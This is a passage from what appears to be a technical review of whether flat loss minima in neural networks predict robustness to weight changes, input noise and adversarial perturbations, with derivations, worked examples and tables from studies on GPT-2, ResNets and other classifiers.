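They trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for 300,000 steps with $\sigma = 0.01$. They trained a second model in the ordinary way with the optimiser AdamW. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca with AdamW and measured how much of its original ability each model lost.

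| Measure | Ordinary, before | Ordinary, after | Weight noise, before | Weight noise, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on OpenWebText | 2.94 | 3.49 | 2.97 | 3.37 |
| Perplexity on LAMBADA | 38.3 | 94.1 | 40.8 | 80.1 |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA | 32.4% | 26.8% | 32.9% | 28.3% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The noise-trained model started with a slightly higher loss, but its loss on the original data rose by 0.40 instead of 0.55. It learned the new task at nearly the same rate. Noise during training therefore reduced forgetting but did not prevent it.

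In shorter runs of 40,000 steps, Chen and colleagues compared their method with sharpness-aware minimisation and with continuous dropout, which multiplies the network's activations by random factors. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText after adding random noise of length 390 to the weights, and after fine-tuning that moved the weights a distance of only 3.9.

| Training method | Undisturbed | Random noise | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
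| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| Sharpness-aware, radius 1 | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Continuous dropout, 0.1 | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| Weight noise | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

In every row of the table, fine-tuning did more damage to the original ability than random noise of 100 times the length. Chen and colleagues argue that random noise gives an upper bound on the damage from well-intentioned fine-tuning, since fine-tuning is meant to improve the model, but the table doesn't support this for changes of equal length.

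They also report a strict correspondence between tolerance of noise and resistance to forgetting, but the model trained with continuous dropout tolerated noise much better than the ordinary one and still forgot more on all three datasets. Training with weight noise did best in each column at these distances. After shorter moves on web text and mathematics, sharpness-aware training retained slightly more of the original ability but needed twice as much computation per step.

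## Whether flatness in the weights protects against changes to the input

A network can tolerate noise in its weights and still fail when its input changes slightly. However, in any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, some weight changes have exactly the same effect as a change to the input.

### Rewriting an input change as a weight change

Let $W$ be the weight matrix of the first layer and $\delta$ a change to the input $x$. Since $x^Tx = \|x\|^2$,

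$$W(x+\delta) = \left(W + \frac{W\delta x^T}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

Changing the input $x$ by $\delta$ has the same effect on the prediction as changing the first-layer weights $W$ by $W\delta x^T/\|x\|^2$, because the later layers receive the same values in both cases. This weight change has norm $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$, which is at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$.

In the cat–dog–horse classifier, moving the input from $(2, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ produces a tie between cat and horse. The matching weight change subtracts $(0.4, 0.2)$ from both the cat and dog weights and adds $(0.8, 0.4)$ to the horse weights, for a length of 1.10. The shortest weight change that produces the same tie leaves the dog weights alone and has length 0.95.

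The identity turns a distance in parameter space into a guarantee for inputs. Suppose no change to the first layer shorter than $d$ flips the prediction on $x$. Every input change that flips it corresponds to a weight change of length at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|/\|x\|$, so

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{d\,\|x\|}{\|W\|}$$

For the example, this guarantees a distance of 0.57 to the decision boundary in input space, and the true distance is 1.

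A network could resist every small input change and still be fragile to changes in its weights, because many weight changes have effects that no input change can reproduce. If the first layer has 1,000 neurons and the input has 784 pixels, input changes can shift the layer's output in at most 784 independent directions, while weight changes can shift it in all 1,000.

### Why average flatness is not enough

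The guarantee depends on the shortest harmful weight change, but flatness measures usually average over directions. If the input has $D$ entries, random noise of length $\ell$ in the first layer's weights shifts the layer's output by about $\ell\|x\|/\sqrt{D}$. A weight change of the same length with the form $W\delta x^T/\|x\|^2$ shifts it by $\ell\|x\|$. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, this second shift is about 388 times as large, so tolerance of random weight noise is weak evidence that a network tolerates the second kind of change.

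Averaging the loss over a dataset further hides the effect of these weight changes, because each one is matched to a single input. On another input $x'$, the weight change that matches $\delta$ shifts the layer's output by $W\delta$ multiplied by $x^Tx'/\|x\|^2$, which is zero if the two inputs are perpendicular. In the extreme case, a weight change could raise the loss on one of 50,000 training images by 5 and leave the others unaffected, which would raise the average loss by only 0.0001. Every image could therefore have an adversarial perturbation of this kind without any visible steep direction in the loss landscape.

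Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, applied the identity inside the network, at a layer with weights $W$ and feature vector $\phi$. Replacing $\phi$ by $\phi + A\phi$ has the same effect as replacing $W$ by $W + WA$, for any matrix $A$. They then averaged over all rotations $A$, with the feature change scaled to a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the feature vector's length. At a local minimum, if the correct labels stay the same nearby, the loss rises on average by about

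$$\frac{\epsilon^2}{2m}\,\kappa$$

where $m$ is the number of features and $\kappa$ is a curvature measure that combines the layer's Hessian with its weights. An attacker would pick the worst rotation instead of an average one, and the curvature term for a single example can then be as large as $\epsilon^2\kappa/2$. With 512 features, that is up to 512 times the average. Petzka and colleagues wanted to explain accuracy on new data, for which an average is reasonable.

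### Two earlier bounds on input sensitivity

Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, used the derivative version of the identity. Let $f$ be a network's single output, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to the numbers $Wx$ that leave the first matrix. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $gx^T$, of length $\|g\|\,\|x\|$. The gradient with respect to the input is $W^Tg$, of length at most $\|W\|\,\|g\|$. Dividing one by the other gives

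$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

Curvature enters through the training loss. With squared error $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ and a network that fits every training example exactly, the Hessian trace equals the average of $\|\nabla_\theta f\|^2$, where $\theta$ contains all the weights. Hence

$$\text{average of } \|\nabla_x f\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|^2}{\min_i \|x_i\|^2}\,\operatorname{tr} H$$

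This bound is small only if the total curvature is small, which is a much stronger condition than a small average per direction. A network with a million parameters and a trace of 1,000 has an average curvature of only 0.001, but if $\|W\|$ equals the length of the shortest input, the bound still allows a root-mean-square input slope of 31.6. With 50,000 training examples, the slope at a single example could be up to 224 times that value.

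The bound also depends on the size of the first layer's weights. Multiplying those weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the function unchanged but can make the bound far looser. Ma and Ying argue that stochastic gradient descent avoids such solutions because it roughly preserves the balance between adjacent layers. In one fully connected network, the norm of the first layer rose from 1.03 to 2.27 during 50,000 iterations and had almost stopped growing by the end.

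Ma and Ying compared weight gradients with input gradients in that network, trained on small images of clothing, and in a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10. The two were strongly correlated across solutions, and both were smaller after training with large learning rates or small batches. Ma and Ying say their theory covers convolutional networks, but the inequality can fail when a network reuses weights. For example, let $f = a_1 c x_1 + a_2 c x_2$, where the first layer applies the same weight $c$ to both inputs. With $c = 1$, $x = (1, 1)$ and $a = (1, -1)$, changing $c$ has no effect on $f$, but the input gradient has length 1.41. The VGG-11 result is therefore an empirical correlation that the inequality does not explain.

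Their theory also bounds how much the output can change near a training example, which they present as a form of adversarial robustness. The bound combines the input gradient with a limit on how steep the minimum can be before gradient descent moves away from it. In the simplest version, one factor in the permitted slope is already about 1.4 million for 50,000 examples, a million weights, batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.1. Controlling higher moments of the gradients reduces this factor but requires a stronger form of stability. The theorem shows how flatness could limit input sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the limit is strict enough to matter.

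Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, extended the connection to the gradient of the loss and measured both sides as networks grew wider. Their theorem covers squared error near a critical point, where the average weight gradient is zero:

$$\frac{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}{\|W\|^2}\;\text{average of } \|\nabla_x \ell\|^2 \;\le\; 2\,\ell_{\max}\operatorname{tr} H + \text{smaller terms}$$

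Here $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest loss on any training example. It appears because the gradient of $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$ is the error $f-y$ times the gradient of $f$, and the squared error is twice the loss. As the network fits the data better, $\ell_{\max}$ approaches zero and so does the bound, even if the output is still very sensitive to the input. So a small input gradient of the loss is weaker evidence of robustness than a small input gradient of the output.

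Gamba and colleagues trained convolutional networks and ResNet-18s of up to 64 different widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels changed at random. They left out weight decay and batch normalisation to keep them from affecting the result. The typical Jacobian norm at the training images rose with width until the networks were just able to fit all the labels, then fell, as Khromov and Singh also found. The Hessian trace and the input gradient of the loss peaked at nearly the same width. The Jacobian norm followed the same pattern on test images and even on random noise.

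These results agree with the theorem but test it only indirectly. The networks were trained with cross-entropy, while the theorem concerns squared error. Changing the width also changed both curvature and input sensitivity, so the experiment can't show that reducing curvature reduces input sensitivity. Gamba and colleagues did not attack the networks or measure their margins, and the distance to the decision boundary depends on both margin and slope.

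### Relative sharpness at the last layer

Later work moved the argument to the last layer, where cross-entropy has a simple Hessian. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, split a classifier into a feature extractor $\phi$ and a final weight matrix $W$. They used relative sharpness, the trace of the Hessian for the last layer multiplied by $\|W\|^2$, which is an upper bound on Petzka and colleagues' $\kappa$. For one example with class probabilities $p_j$, it equals

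$$\kappa_{\text{Tr}} = \|W\|^2 \;\cdot\; \sum_j p_j(1-p_j) \;\cdot\; \|\phi(x)\|^2$$

Relative sharpness is the product of the size of the weights, the uncertainty of the prediction and the size of the features. In the cat–dog–horse classifier, which has no feature extractor, these are 8, 0.273 and 5, so relative sharpness is 10.9. Petzka and colleagues' more exact measure gives 2.3. The formula does not use the correct label, so relative sharpness is the same whether the input is a cat or a dog.

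To bound the effect of an input change, Walter and colleagues

1. use the extractor's Lipschitz constant $L$ to limit how far the features can move,
2. rewrite the feature change as a change to $W$,
3. expand the loss around the present weights.

If the input moves by at most $\delta$, the loss rises by no more than

$$\frac{L^2\delta^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa_{\text{Tr}} + \frac{km L^6\delta^3}{24r^3}$$

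where $k$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of features and $r$ a lower limit on the length of the feature vector. Inputs must have length at most 1, and the weights must be at a minimum of the loss on the example in question.

Relative sharpness affects only the first term of the bound, which can be much smaller than the second. With 10 classes, 512 features, $L = 10$, $r = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the first term is $0.005\,\kappa_{\text{Tr}}$ and the second is 213. Even at $\delta = 0.001$, the second term is 0.21. Walter and colleagues offer the bound as an account of how the loss near an input depends on curvature, not as a tight guarantee.

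### The missing first-order term

A more serious problem is that the bound omits the gradient by assuming the loss is at a minimum. Cross-entropy on a single example has no minimum at finite weights, because a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further. Walter and colleagues also state a robustness radius for a whole dataset, assuming only that the average loss is at a minimum. The average gradient is then zero, but individual examples can still have nonzero gradients that cancel one another.

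*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Three training examples have the same input, $x = 1$. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so the best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input to 0.99 raises the loss for class 1 by 0.00232, but the formula's bound on the rise is 0.000011, over 210 times too small. For a permitted rise of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.030, although a change of 0.01 already raises the loss by more than the permitted amount.

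Opazo also tested the effect of omitting the first-order term on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images and changing the features in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the feature vector's length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image and every network. At 0.1%, the first-order term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. Flatness is therefore of little use for predicting the effect of very small changes, which depends more on the slope than on the curvature.

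The bound becomes valid if it keeps the slope. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and let $D_W$ be the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For every feature change $v$,

$$\text{rise in loss} \;\le\; \|v\|\,\|g\| + \frac{D_W^2}{8}\,\|v\|^2$$

The second term is valid everywhere because the curvature along any direction is at most $D_W^2/4$, whatever the softmax probabilities are. For the cat–dog–horse classifier, $\|g\| = 0.170$ and $D_W = 3.16$. A loss below $\ln 2$ ensures a correct prediction, so any rise of less than 0.523 is safe. The bound guarantees that the rise stays below this limit up to a distance of 0.58, which is almost the same as the 0.57 from the first-layer argument.

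The corrected bound held in all of Opazo's tests on the ResNets. It was about 4% above the true rise for the smallest changes, but 38 times too high for changes of 1%. To cover changes in the input, it still needs a Lipschitz constant for the feature extractor, and such constants are often large overestimates.

Opazo found another weakness in relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts all logits equally, so the probabilities stay the same, but $\|W\|^2$ changes and can become arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average weight vector first removes this effect and, in the example, lowers relative sharpness from 10.9 to 9.1. The correction was also small for ordinarily trained ResNets, about 10% at the start of training and less later.

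### What multiplying the logits changes

Walter and colleagues tested the role of flatness by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. They focused on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and used a weak attack that moved each image by at most 0.025 in 25 steps. The original network still classified 90.33% of the test images correctly after the attack. They then measured the loss of the rescaled networks along the same attack paths.

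Larger factors flattened the loss around each image. With large factors, the loss was almost the same at the end of most paths as at the start. In one example, the loss rose from the first step with a factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed nearly constant before rising suddenly. The point at which it rose varied between images, and images with lower relative sharpness in the original network tended to have wider flat regions.

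But multiplying all logits by a positive number doesn't change any prediction, so the smallest adversarial perturbation stays the same. (Any bias in the last layer has to be multiplied by the same number.) The rescaled networks therefore have a flatter loss near the original images, but their predictions are no harder to change by perturbing those images.

The table illustrates the effect for the cat–dog–horse classifier, giving relative sharpness at $(2, 1)$ and the rise in the loss after moves of 0.5 and 1.5 towards the boundary with horse. The prediction flips at a distance of 1 in every row.

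| Factor | Relative sharpness | Rise after 0.5 | Rise after 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.146 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 10.9 | 0.137 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.045 | 3.03 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0006 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 0.0000003 | 15.0 |

As the factor grows, the low-loss region fills more of the space up to the boundary, but the boundary itself doesn't move.

The first row of the table is an exception to Walter and colleagues' rule that smaller factors make a network sharper. Relative sharpness also contains $\|W\|^2$, so shrinking the weights lowers it once the prediction is uncertain. The rule holds when the network is confident enough that the change in uncertainty outweighs the change in weight size.

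A similar explanation applies to the relationship between the width of the flat region and sharpness at the original image. An image with a large margin has low uncertainty, and therefore low relative sharpness. It may also lie farther from the boundary, provided the margin does not fall proportionally faster. Relative sharpness could then predict the width of the flat region simply because it reflects the margin.

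Other measures of curvature also depend on confidence. Walter and colleagues argue that if a network classifies an example correctly, multiplying the logits by an increasingly large factor drives a broad class of sharpness scores to zero, because the Hessian shrinks exponentially while the weights grow only in proportion to the factor. Their stated condition is too weak, since it also admits scores that depend only on the weights, and those scores grow. But the argument works for scores that multiply a power of the weight norm by a positive power of the Hessian norm, including relative sharpness.

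High confidence at the output also flattens the loss with respect to earlier layers. In a ReLU network, the curvature in the Hessian block for each layer's weights comes from the curvature of the loss at the output, propagated back through the later weights. When the Hessian with respect to the output vanishes, so do all these blocks. The loss may therefore be flat in the early layers because the last layer is confident, even if the features are very sensitive to the input. Walter and colleagues exclude transformers from this part of the argument because attention adds further curvature.

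### Low curvature on the wrong side of the boundary

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues followed a stronger attack, which could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Along the attack path, relative sharpness first rose to a peak, then fell almost to zero while the loss climbed. The peak marks the decision boundary, where the network is most uncertain. Past it, the network grew confident in the wrong class. They call this region the "Uncanny Valley".

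The closed form predicts this pattern, since $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1. For a two-class classifier, the loss and its first two derivatives with respect to the margin are:

| Margin | Loss | Slope | Curvature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0.693 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 4.018 | −0.982 | 0.018 |

The curvature is the same for a confident correct prediction as for an equally confident mistake, but the slope is about 55 times as steep for the mistake. Cross-entropy with the correct label rises almost linearly around the mistake, so its curvature is low even though its gradient is large. Walter and colleagues describe this region as a flat valley where gradients nearly vanish, which is not true of this loss.

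Low relative sharpness at an input shows only that the network is confident relative to the size of its weights and features. Using it as a sign of robustness would also require knowing that the prediction is correct and comparing the margin with how quickly it can fall as the input changes.

### When flatness does constrain the function

The dependence on confidence also explains why Ma and Ying's argument doesn't carry over directly from squared error to classification. With squared error, an example that is fit exactly contributes to the Hessian the outer product of the output's gradient in the weights with itself. With logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, this term is also multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. At a margin of 10 this factor is 0.000045, so the network's output can change rapidly near such an example without adding much curvature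 to the loss.

Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, made this precise for networks with one input and one hidden layer. They placed $n$ training points at equal distances between −1 and 1 and gave them arbitrary labels. For every choice of labels, there are weights that fit all of them with margin $\gamma$ and whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most a constant times

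$$(n^2\gamma + 1)\,e^{-\gamma}$$

With 80 points and a margin of 30, this expression is about 0.00000002. If two neighbouring points have opposite labels, the function must rise or fall by 60 over a distance of 0.025, a slope of 2,370, and the decision boundary lies 0.013 from each point. Raising the margin to 60 doubles the slope and flattens the loss landscape further, but leaves the boundary in the same place. Earlier work found that with squared error, every solution that fits noisy labels exactly must be sharp.

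Flatness constrains the function where its predictions are uncertain. Qiao and Wang call a training point uncertain if its logit lies between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ for a chosen threshold $\gamma$. They prove that a flat solution with a low training loss can bend only a limited amount in total between the outermost uncertain points, but their theorem doesn't limit bending outside that interval.

With a higher threshold, more points count as uncertain, which widens the interval. But the limit on bending becomes weaker, because it contains a factor of $1/(p(1-p))$ calculated at the threshold. This factor is 5 for a threshold of 1, 150 for a threshold of 5 and 22,000 for a threshold of 10. If the network is confident about every training point, no useful threshold exists and flatness provides no guarantee.

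In Qiao and Wang's experiments, gradient descent did not end at the jagged solutions, especially when there were many training points. They used 80 to 400 points with noisy labels and a network with 400 hidden neurons. Large learning rates led to flatter minima and simpler functions than small ones. The theorem can be informative when labels are noisy and the network doesn't fit them all, because many points then remain uncertain. It is less informative for an image classifier that fits its training set with large margins. The theorem also covers only a single input variable, and it concerns accuracy on new data rather than on perturbed inputs.

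### Networks with the same function but different weights

A network's tolerance of input changes can also differ from its tolerance of weight changes for reasons other than confidence. In *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning*, Cicek and Soatto (2018) trained three networks that differed only in width, with 1,000, 2,500 and 10,000 neurons per hidden layer, to separate two crescent-shaped clusters of points in a plane. The training method encouraged the output to stay the same under small adversarial changes to the input. All three networks learned the same decision boundary and almost identical output probabilities, so they were equally robust to input changes.

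Cicek and Soatto then changed the trained weights step by step in the direction that raised the loss fastest. The wider the network, the more steps it took before the loss rose noticeably. In each case the loss stayed nearly constant at first and then rose sharply. They conclude that robustness to input changes does not determine robustness to weight changes.

The conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence that wider networks have more distant boundaries in parameter space, because Cicek and Soatto counted steps and did not report the distance covered. Step length depended on the gradient, so a network with smaller gradients would move a shorter distance in the same number of steps.

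For random noise, there is an exact analysis. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks with two layers, $W_2W_1x$, trained with squared error. Many pairs of matrices fit the data equally well. Adding independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the inputs gives an expected loss of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2W_1\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

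which depends only on the product of the two matrices. Adding noise to the weights instead, with suitably scaled variances, gives an expected loss proportional to

$$\|W_1X\|^2 + \|W_2\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. This depends on how the network divides the work between its layers. Input noise therefore favors solutions with the smallest overall map, whereas weight noise favors solutions with small hidden activations and small output weights.

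Networks can be equally robust to input noise but differ greatly in how flat the loss is around their weights. A two-layer linear network with one weight per layer maps the input 1 to the output 1 whenever its weights multiply to 1. The weight pairs $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ therefore compute the same function, so input noise affects them equally. But small independent noise of the same size on both weights adds about 50 times as much expected loss to the second pair.

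The opposite case arises when part of the input is unused in the training data. For example, the first network could have a second input that is always zero during training and connects to the hidden neuron with a weight of 10. Weight noise would affect the training loss as before, because the new weight always multiplies zero. But noise on both inputs would add 101 times as much expected loss as it would if that weight were zero. This is consistent with the identity between input and weight changes, because the extra weight raises $\|W_1\|$ from 1 to about 10, which reduces the guaranteed distance in input space by the same factor.

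Some solutions tolerate noise in both the inputs and the weights. Braun and colleagues show that the solutions with the smallest total squared weights always minimise the damage from input noise. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction, these solutions minimise the damage from weight noise too. The trade-off between tolerating input noise and tolerating weight noise therefore depends partly on the data, and keeping the weights small can reduce it.

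Braun and colleagues checked whether the separation also occurs in ReLU networks. They trained eight networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST digits, starting from small random weights. They then changed the weights in four ways that left the outputs on the training data the same:

- Adding weights along input directions that the training images never use made the networks more sensitive to input noise, but not to weight noise.
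- Rescaling neurons, by multiplying the weights into each one and dividing the weights out of it, made them more sensitive to weight noise only.
- Adding neurons with no outgoing weights had the same effect, because noise connected these neurons to the output.
- Duplicating neurons and halving their outgoing weights also increased sensitivity to weight noise, but less, since the noise in the copies partly averaged out.

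The researchers built these networks by hand, so the result shows that a network can tolerate one kind of change, to its weights or its input, without tolerating the other, but not that this is common in practice. The original networks, trained from small weights, had neither weakness to the same degree. Ordinary training may therefore produce both tolerances together, even though neither implies the other.

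## How well geometry predicts robustness across trained networks

Hand-built networks can tolerate one kind of noise and not the other, but they may be unlike networks produced by ordinary training. Researchers have studied trained networks through comparisons, where they measure geometry and robustness in many networks and check whether the two are correlated, and through interventions, where they change the training to improve the geometry and check whether robustness also improves. Interventions give better evidence of causation, although a change in training rarely affects only the geometry.

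### How to score robustness

Researchers usually measure robustness to random input noise by accuracy on corrupted images. Benchmarks such as CIFAR10-C apply impulse noise, JPEG compression, contrast changes and other corruptions to a standard test set at five levels of severity, and the score averages over all of them. Levene and Harris's test with Gaussian noise instead gives the error at each noise level, so two networks can rank differently under weak and strong noise. For worst-case input changes, the score is the robust error, which is the share of test images that a network misclassifies after an attack of limited size.

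Accuracy under noise also depends on accuracy without it. A network whose accuracy falls from 90% to 70% when noise is added still scores higher with noise than one that falls from 75% to 69%, although it loses more than three times as many percentage points.

Measuring flatness as the average rise in the loss at a fixed radius around the weights already measures tolerance of weight noise, so a correlation between the two would mean little. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with weight noise and found that it tolerated such noise better, which shows that the training worked but doesn't show that geometry explains robustness. A harder test is whether networks with flatter loss around their weights are also more robust to changes in the input.

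### Flatness among adversarially trained networks

The highest correlations come from adversarially trained networks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They measured flatness as the rise in loss on attacked images when the weights change. They computed a new attack after every weight change, because one designed for the old weights would be too weak. They limited the size of each change relative to the norm of each layer's weights. The average-case measure used ten random changes of up to 50% of that norm, and the worst-case measure used the most damaging change they could find within 0.075% of it.

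Across all networks, the loss on attacked test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case rise and 0.54 with the worst-case rise. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness. Rescaling the weights of one network changed that eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting the network's robustness.

The table shows some of the variants. Early stopping ends training when robustness on held-out images is best. The flatness figures are for networks trained to the end.

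| Training | Robust error | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise | Robust error with early stopping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |
| Softened labels | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Smoother activation function (SiLU) | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Optimiser that seeks flat regions | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Extra task without labels | 57.1% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 56.8% |
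| Worst-case weight changes | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

The flatter networks usually had lower robust error, but four variants with similar average-case rises in loss (0.28 to 0.35) had robust errors from 48.9% to 58.6%. The network with SiLU activation was sharper than the standard one in the average case but more robust.

Much of the correlation seems to come from overfitting. During long adversarial training, robustness keeps improving on the training images but eventually declines on test images as the loss landscape becomes sharper. Stutz and colleagues sorted the variants into three groups by final robust error, which averaged 54.3%, 58.7% and 61.0%. With early stopping, the averages were 53.6%, 56.0% and 54.4%, so the least robust group almost caught up with the most robust one. Flatness at the end of training therefore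 mainly reflects how well a variant avoided overfitting.

Confidence could also produce part of the correlation. If a network misclassifies an attacked image by a wide margin, the loss on that image is roughly the size of that margin. Doubling all the logits roughly doubles both this loss and its rise under weight noise without changing any prediction. Consistent with this, softened labels, which discourage extreme confidence, nearly halved the average-case rise but lowered the robust error by only 1.6 points.

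### Training against worst-case weight changes

An intervention preceded this comparison. Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, added a search for harmful weight changes to adversarial training. For each batch of images, their method

1. attacks the images,
2. moves the weights a short way in the direction that most raises the average loss on the attacked images,
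3. computes the gradient at the disturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones.

The disturbance is at most 0.5% or 1% of the norm of each layer's weights. The extra step adds about 8% to training time.

The method improved robustness on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack at the end of training from 44.4% to 54.7%. Much of the gain again comes from avoiding overfitting. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the method added 11.4 points at the end of training but 5.8 when each network was measured at its best point in training. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 9.5 and 3.5 points. Early stopping alone would not have produced the 5.8- and 3.5-point gains. Under a stronger set of attacks, the method raised a larger network's accuracy by 0.5 to 3.1 points across five kinds of adversarial training.

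Flattening the loss landscape was not enough by itself to make networks robust. Wu and colleagues also tried random weight changes during training, which had almost no effect on robustness until they reached 30% of the length of the weights and reduced it from 60%. Random changes equal in length to the weights flattened the loss along random directions about as much as worst-case changes of 0.5% did, but the network fitted its training data poorly and was less robust. Worst-case changes of 2% gave the flattest landscape of the sizes tested but also lowered robustness under attack.

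Wu and colleagues conclude that a flat loss landscape narrows the gap between robustness on training images and on test images. Whether test robustness also rises depends on how robust the network is on its training images. Their method also shrank the weights in the deeper layers, so flatness was not the only property that changed.

### Lipschitz bounds and the choice of optimiser

The local Lipschitz constant should predict input robustness more directly than flatness does, because it measures sensitivity to the input. Xu and Sivaranjani's results are consistent with this, but they compared only one pair of networks. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) makes a broader comparison, using networks trained on seven image datasets with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with two adaptive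 optimisers, Adam and RMSProp.

Accuracy on undisturbed images differed little between the optimisers. With Gaussian noise or either of two kinds of attack, the SGD networks were clearly more accurate. Ma and colleagues averaged the three accuracies and compared them with the product of layer norms, an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Four of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Bound, SGD | Bound, Adam | Bound, RMSProp | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, RMSProp |
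| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 3.80 | 5.75 | 6.21 | 78.0% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8 | 28.7 | 37.8 | 63.2% | 57.7% | 56.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 41.7 | 55.7% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Caltech101 | 18.5 | 26.2 | 45.8 | 71.4% | 55.0% | 53.2% |

Training with SGD gave the smallest bound and the highest accuracy on all seven datasets. Between Adam and RMSProp, the one with the smaller bound also had the higher accuracy on five of the seven.

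The ordering of the bounds predicts robustness much better than their size does. On CIFAR-100, Adam's bound was less than 4% above SGD's, yet Adam's accuracy was 10 points lower. On Caltech101, RMSProp's bound was 75% above Adam's, but its accuracy was only 2 points lower. The bound is loose, and Ma and colleagues did not report the margins needed to convert it into a distance to the decision boundary.

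They explain the difference with a linear model whose input has three frequency components, one of which is always zero in the training data. If the model has weights $w$, an input change of length $\varepsilon$ changes its output by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|$, so unnecessary weight makes it more fragile. Plain gradient descent never changes the weight on the unused component, because the gradient there is zero. A simplified version of Adam changes every weight on the raw inputs by the same amount, regardless of gradient size, and together these equal steps change the weight on the unused component.

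In a simulation where the useful weights were 5 and 10, gradient descent and the simplified Adam both learned them. However, the worst-case damage from an input change was 14.6% higher with the simplified Adam. This corresponds to a weight of about 4.3 on the unused component, compared with 0.02 after gradient descent. Braun and colleagues built the same weakness into their networks by hand and found that it did not affect sensitivity to weight noise.

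### Sharper networks that handle corruption better

The main evidence against flatness as a predictor comes from Mason-Williams and colleagues. They trained image classifiers of three types, ResNet-18, VGG19 and a vision transformer (ViT), which is a transformer applied to patches of an image. They then tested common ways of regularising the training:

- weight decay,
- data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images,
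- sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM),
- SAM combined with either of the others.

Each setting had ten networks, trained from different random seeds. Networks with the same seed had the same initial weights and order of training data regardless of method, so each regularised network had an unregularised counterpart.

They measured sharpness in three ways. The first was Petzka and colleagues' last-layer curvature, known as relative flatness even though a higher value means a sharper minimum. The second was the Fisher–Rao norm, which combines the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The third was the average change in the loss at 100 weight settings very close to the trained weights. Rescaling the layers does not affect the first two measures in networks that meet their assumptions.

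The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Points lost | Last-layer curvature | Fisher–Rao norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unregularised | 72.0% | 58.6% | 13.4 | 34.6 | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 13.5 | 59.8 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 13.1 | 75.1 | 0.107 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 67.1% | 13.1 | 88.8 | 0.127 |
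| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 19.8 | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 19.4 | 4,971 | 5.57 |

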